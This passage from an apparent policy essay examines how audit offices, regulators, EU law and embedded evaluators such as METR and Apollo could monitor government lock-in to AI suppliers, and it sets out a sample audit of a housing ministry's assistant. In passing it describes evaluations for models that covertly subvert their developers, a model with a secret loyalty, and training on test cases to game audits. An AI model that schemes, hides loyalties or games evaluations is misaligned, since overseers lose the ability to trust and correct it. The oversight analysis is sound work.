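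GPS lies between these cases. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000, and could have done so again. Europe built its own system, Galileo, which began service in 2016, and many phones now combine signals from several systems. Users therefore have an alternative and can notice if one signal is wrong.

Like the cables, an AI assistant has an owner who can change its behaviour while the service continues, so a lack of alternatives matters more than it would for electricity. But several companies sell similar models, and buyers can fall back on open-weight ones. Jedlička thinks the choice between open-weight and closed models is already shaping how AI develops, much as similar choices shaped the computer industry.

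These six examples have the same weakness as many studies of tipping points, because anyone who picks them already knows how they ended. A fairer test would list every technology that one government depended on in, say, 1900, score each one using only what people knew at the time, and count how many suppliers gained political control.

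## Who could do the monitoring, and with what powers?

The early signs of lock-in are spread across a ministry's case files, the operator's chat logs and a purchasing agency's contract, and no oversight body can demand all three. An audit office is probably the closest fit, because it can already inspect a ministry's files and can report a weakness without accusing anyone of causing it. It would still need help from people who can test AI models, and access to data that operators now share only voluntarily.

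### What each body can demand

The powers below are typical of Britain, the United States and the EU, though details differ between countries.

| Body | Data it can demand | What it lacks | Can it examine a condition without an offence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit office | Government files and accounts, some contractors' records | Operators' logs, access to models | Yes |
| Purchasing agency | Whatever it writes into a contract | Case decisions, tools bought elsewhere | Yes, for value and continuity |
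| Lobbying registrar | Registrations and spending reports | Contact that the law doesn't count as lobbying | No |
| Election authority | Campaign donations and spending | Chatbots' ordinary answers | Rarely |
| Competition authority | Companies' internal documents, prices and sales | Effects on policy | Often, for market power |
| Financial supervisor | Banks' supplier contracts and exit plans | Anything about ministries | Yes, for financial stability |
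| EU AI Office | Model documentation, access to models for testing | The files of a model's users | Yes, for systemic risk |
| AI safety institute | Usually nothing | Case files, most private logs | Yes, if companies cooperate |

The UK's National Audit Office examines whether departments use money economically, efficiently and effectively, but the National Audit Act 1983 stops it from questioning the merits of their policy objectives. That limit suits this work because auditors could report that an update to the housing ministry's assistant made decisions harsher, and leave ministers to decide how generous housing support should be. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office can sue an agency that withholds records. It counted the tax agency's AI uses even though half of them were never made public. The main weakness of audit offices is that they usually recommend changes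 and can't order them.

A purchasing agency has the most leverage before a ministry signs a contract. It can then insist on monthly usage figures for each task, notice of updates, and copies of old versions for testing. But it may be a poor judge of its own purchases. The US General Services Administration publicises how many employees its AI agreements reach, so it has little reason to look for agencies that adopted AI too fast.

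Competition authorities have stronger powers over companies. Under a 2024 law, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can impose special rules on a company with substantial and entrenched power in a digital market, without finding that it broke any law. In October 2025 it designated Google as such a company in general search, but left the Gemini assistant out for the time being. Regulating a company because of its market position is close to the condition-based approach that influence without demands requires. But a ministry could depend entirely on a supplier with 5% of the national market, and a competition authority would have no reason to notice.

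AI safety institutes have the right skills but few powers. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute helped run the persuasion experiments with elite debaters and canvassers, but the institute can't compel a company to hand over a model. Its priorities also determine what it studies. For example, the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 that Woodward and Rogoyski describe covered only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

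One could leave the monitoring to each ministry, which knows its own work best. Burnat and Davidson give a reason not to. In their model, a supplier's expected penalty for harm is

expected penalty = F × q × (p + Δ)

F is the penalty, q is the chance of harm, p is the chance that the supplier's documents and the customer's monitoring produce usable evidence, and Δ is the additional exposure from independent audits. Lock-in lowers p by discouraging monitoring but doesn't affect Δ.

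In their worked example, an audit with Δ = 1 cuts the chance of harm from 27% to zero. That is a very strong audit, but with the same numbers a Δ of about 0.42 would be enough, however high the switching cost. Real audits may fall well short of this. Burnat and Davidson point out that companies often negotiate which data an auditor sees and what the auditor may publish.

### What European law covers

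Since October 2025, researchers can ask a national regulator under the EU's Digital Services Act to vet them and to require a company to provide private data for studying systemic risks. These risks include negative effects on elections and public debate, whether or not anyone intends them. The companies covered are online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which face the Act's strictest rules and must also assess these risks themselves.

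Public data is often difficult to access too. Burnat and Davidson cite their earlier work on X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta, where technical restrictions blocked independent checks. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The DSA covers some chatbots more clearly than others. A chatbot built into a large platform falls under that platform's duties, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over its use of Grok. The DSA applies less clearly to a separate assistant, because a private answer to one user isn't a post that a platform spreads to the public. The assistant's web search may count as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation, and the Commission began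 to consider whether to designate it. A designation that covered only search could leave out answers the model gives from its training alone. The housing ministry's assistant, with 3,000 users, would fall outside these rules altogether.

The EU's AI Act applies to the models themselves. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and impose fines. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks in their most advanced models: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

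The code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting of large populations or important decision-makers. A chatbot built to argue covertly against its users' views, like the one in the eight-week experiment, would fit this description. An assistant that lists cost ahead of fairness because of a routine update probably would not, because nobody intended that effect. The Act's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes foreseeable harm to society from a model's reach, so the AI Office could arguably ask about accidental influence as well. However, Burnat and Davidson cite several scholars who think the Office has too few resources to gather the evidence it must collect.

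Any body that studies public opinion through chat records also faces the objection that it is watching lawful speech. Someone who asks an assistant whether immigration is too high has done nothing that a government should record. Research of this kind is already the subject of a diplomatic dispute. In December 2025, the US State Department barred five people from entering the country, accusing them of pushing American platforms to censor Americans. They were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who championed the DSA, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

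The DSA limits who gets data and why. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect personal information. These rules help prevent leaks and commercial misuse, but they offer less protection if a government wants the data for itself. It is safer not to collect people's opinions unless there is a specific reason. An oversight body can begin by testing an assistant's answers, which involves no private conversations. If it finds a slant that matters, a university could run a panel of volunteers and give the oversight body only totals. Volunteers probably care less about privacy than other people, which biases the results, but that seems acceptable if it prevents the state from seeing people's conversations.

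### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He described their role as verifying that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess both models and training (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). By October, six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic promises in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR will publish its results. Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions but can require METR to remove some sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants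 s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

That right can matter a lot. Anthropic could redact anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose this and describe the kinds of evidence removed. Readers could see METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but could not check most of the reasoning behind it.

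METR disagreed with Anthropic in public despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds.

Gyges thinks METR can't be a meaningful check because it lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about staff numbers is also reasonable. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the acceleration study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments,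 which removes one conflict of interest but also limits how many people it can send. Amodei compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Still, the public disagreement over the threshold, which came after Gyges wrote, is some evidence that monitors who depend on a company for access can report findings it doesn't welcome.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, the company announced agreements with four organisations.

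| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits on publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and must confirm what employees said unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models used only inside the company |
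| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published later |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of a six-week pilot starting in December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will report what access it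 requested and received. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report.

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but argues that they don't meet that promise, and Transluce says its access is not comparable. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

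None of these published remits includes a company's influence over governments or public opinion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concentrates on models that covertly subvert their developers. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* lists autonomy, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks as the subjects of the outside tests OpenAI arranged for GPT-5. This focus is understandable, since a model that escapes control could do sudden and enormous damage. There is also some overlap between this work and monitoring for influence. An evaluator who searches training data for signs of subversion might also find what made an assistant favour one builder, and a model with a secret loyalty would be deceiving its developer's customers.

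Accenture, a consulting firm, is probably the evaluator that knows most about ministries' dependence on AI, but it also earns money by helping ministries adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the firm will draw on its experience of how businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic acknowledges that embedded evaluation does not yet have standards for access or reporting, or a settled system of funding.

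Evaluators who already work inside a company could take on this monitoring with little extra work. Each year they could report how many government offices use a model for decisions about individuals, which default settings changed, and whether those changes shifted the model's answers on a fixed set of cases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a precedent for this format, because it assessed whole companies instead of single models and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. But the evaluators would still see only the operator's information. They could report that an assistant had become stricter, but someone with access to the ministry's files would have to find out whether officials followed the assistant's advice.

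### One yearly review of the housing ministry

An audit office could lead a review of both sides. Suppose the ministry has 40 local offices that together decide 6,000 housing support applications a month.

The auditors begin by listing the tasks whose interruption for two weeks would harm people or break the law. Staff use the assistant for five of the eight tasks they find, and two more run on other products that use the same underlying model. The model's developer could therefore interrupt seven of the eight tasks, even though the ministry's purchasing records show three suppliers.

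The auditors then draw one of the eight by lot, and ten offices do it for a week without the supplier, on two days' notice. Short notice matters because customers got no warning when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026. Emergency payments continue as normal, and staff rehearse them separately on old cases. The ten offices usually decide about 350 applications a week, but only 210 without the assistant. If the whole ministry slowed down this much, 2,400 extra applicants would be waiting after a month, and nearly 17,000 after an exit as long as the Pentagon's.

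Next, 60 randomly chosen officials each check a set of old cases by themselves, and each set contains five planted serious mistakes. Last year officials caught 70% of the mistakes, and this year they catch 55%. With 300 planted mistakes each year, chance alone could explain a difference of up to about 8 points. The true margin is somewhat wider, because one careless official may miss all five.

For the comparison between offices, a random 20 of the 40 work without the assistant's proposed decisions for a month. They keep its file search, so the delay to applicants should be small. Offices that see the proposals refuse 34% of applications, and the others refuse 30%. But some offices are always stricter than others, and if refusal rates typically vary by 5 points, the margin of error is about 4 points, as large as the difference between the groups. The two groups therefore swap for a second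 month, so that each office can be compared with itself, and the margin falls below 2 points. Officials who have just lost the proposals may still follow the same pattern out of habit, which could obscure the proposals' effect.

A difference of 4 points means 240 more refusals a month. Experienced caseworkers review a sample of decisions, without knowing which office made each one, to find out whether the extra refusals are right.

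The AI safety institute meanwhile gives 1,000 past cases to the current assistant, its previous version and two rival models. If only the current version refuses 34% of them, the change came with the update, and the operator should be able to find the cause. If all four refuse 34%, switching suppliers won't help, and the caseworkers' review is the best evidence of whether the models or the officials are mistaken.

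Finally, the ministry's document system records who or what first drafted each provision in a new rule, and who changed it. The experiment with data analysts showed that an automatic record is more reliable than asking people. If officials left 20% of the assistant's provisions unchanged last year and 50% this year, its drafts may have improved, or officials may have stopped reading them closely. The planted mistakes help to show which explanation is right.

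| Response | Result that would lead to it | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Any one test changes by more than chance can explain | The ministry and supplier have 30 days to answer, and the auditors publish the answers |
| A second supplier | One developer could stop more than half of the critical tasks, and exit time is longer than the notice it must give | The ministry moves a fifth of the work to another developer's model within a year |
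| A halt on further integration | Staff miss over 40% of serious mistakes, and the week without the supplier shows that the ministry could not meet its legal deadlines | The assistant gets no new tasks until the ministry passes a repeat test |

On these numbers, the ministry would face questions about several tests. If the contract let the developer leave with three months' notice, the ministry would need a second supplier, because it would realistically take seven months to exit. Whether the halt applied would depend on how long the law gives the ministry to decide an application. Nobody has tried these thresholds, and the first few reviews should mainly serve to set better ones. A halt requires two failures because each test will produce false positives. A halt also leaves existing uses alone, so a mistaken one would lose the ministry some time savings but would not disrupt anyone's housing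 support.

Most of the review needs no new law. The ministry can require the supplier, by contract, to keep old versions available and share its logs. The auditors should not order the halt, because they would later have to audit the effects of their own decision. A finance ministry that approves technology spending could impose the halt by refusing to fund new uses.

### Keeping the monitors honest

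Whoever can halt a company's growth can also use that power to punish the company. A government could accuse a supplier of excessive "influence" because the supplier's chief executive had criticised the president, or because a rival had given money to the ruling party. The worry is realistic, since a federal court found in the dispute over Claude that some of the measures against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation.

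The usual safeguard is to apply the same published tests to every supplier above a fixed size and let a court review the outcome. Equal treatment provides most of the protection, because a government that wants to hurt one company must also risk embarrassing the companies it favours. However, someone could set the size threshold so that only one company exceeds it. Court review is slower, and in the dispute over Claude the appeals court ruled only after most of the work had moved elsewhere. An order to halt should therefore expire after a few months unless a new test supports it.

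Suppliers and ministries will also learn to pass the tests. A manager who knows which task will lose its supplier can bring in extra staff that week, and a developer that knows the 1,000 cases can train its model on them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) finds it similarly hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on safety benchmarks. She argues that evaluators should publish their evidence and not just their judgement, because there are no settled methods to audit against yet.

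Test cases need to be secret to limit gaming, but outsiders need to see them to check the auditors' work. A reasonable compromise is to choose tasks and offices by lot, use new cases each year, and publish them only after the review. Some gaming would be welcome, because a ministry that trains its staff to work without the assistant all year, in case it is selected, becomes less dependent on the assistant.

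Auditors may rely on the same AI systems as everyone else. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse data for its study of Anthropic. This was a sensible way for a small team to handle a lot of material, and there is no sign that it distorted the result. But if an audit office is auditing a ministry's AI assistant and uses that same assistant to summarise the ministry's files, a tendency to put cost ahead of fairness could affect both the ministry's decisions and the audit report.

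Using another developer's model would help, except against a bias that all the models share. The only complete check is to have people read a random sample of the files without AI and compare their findings with the software's. This is slow, so an office under pressure will be tempted to drop it first. The audit office should therefore take the ministry's test as well, and complete one review a year without its own supplier.
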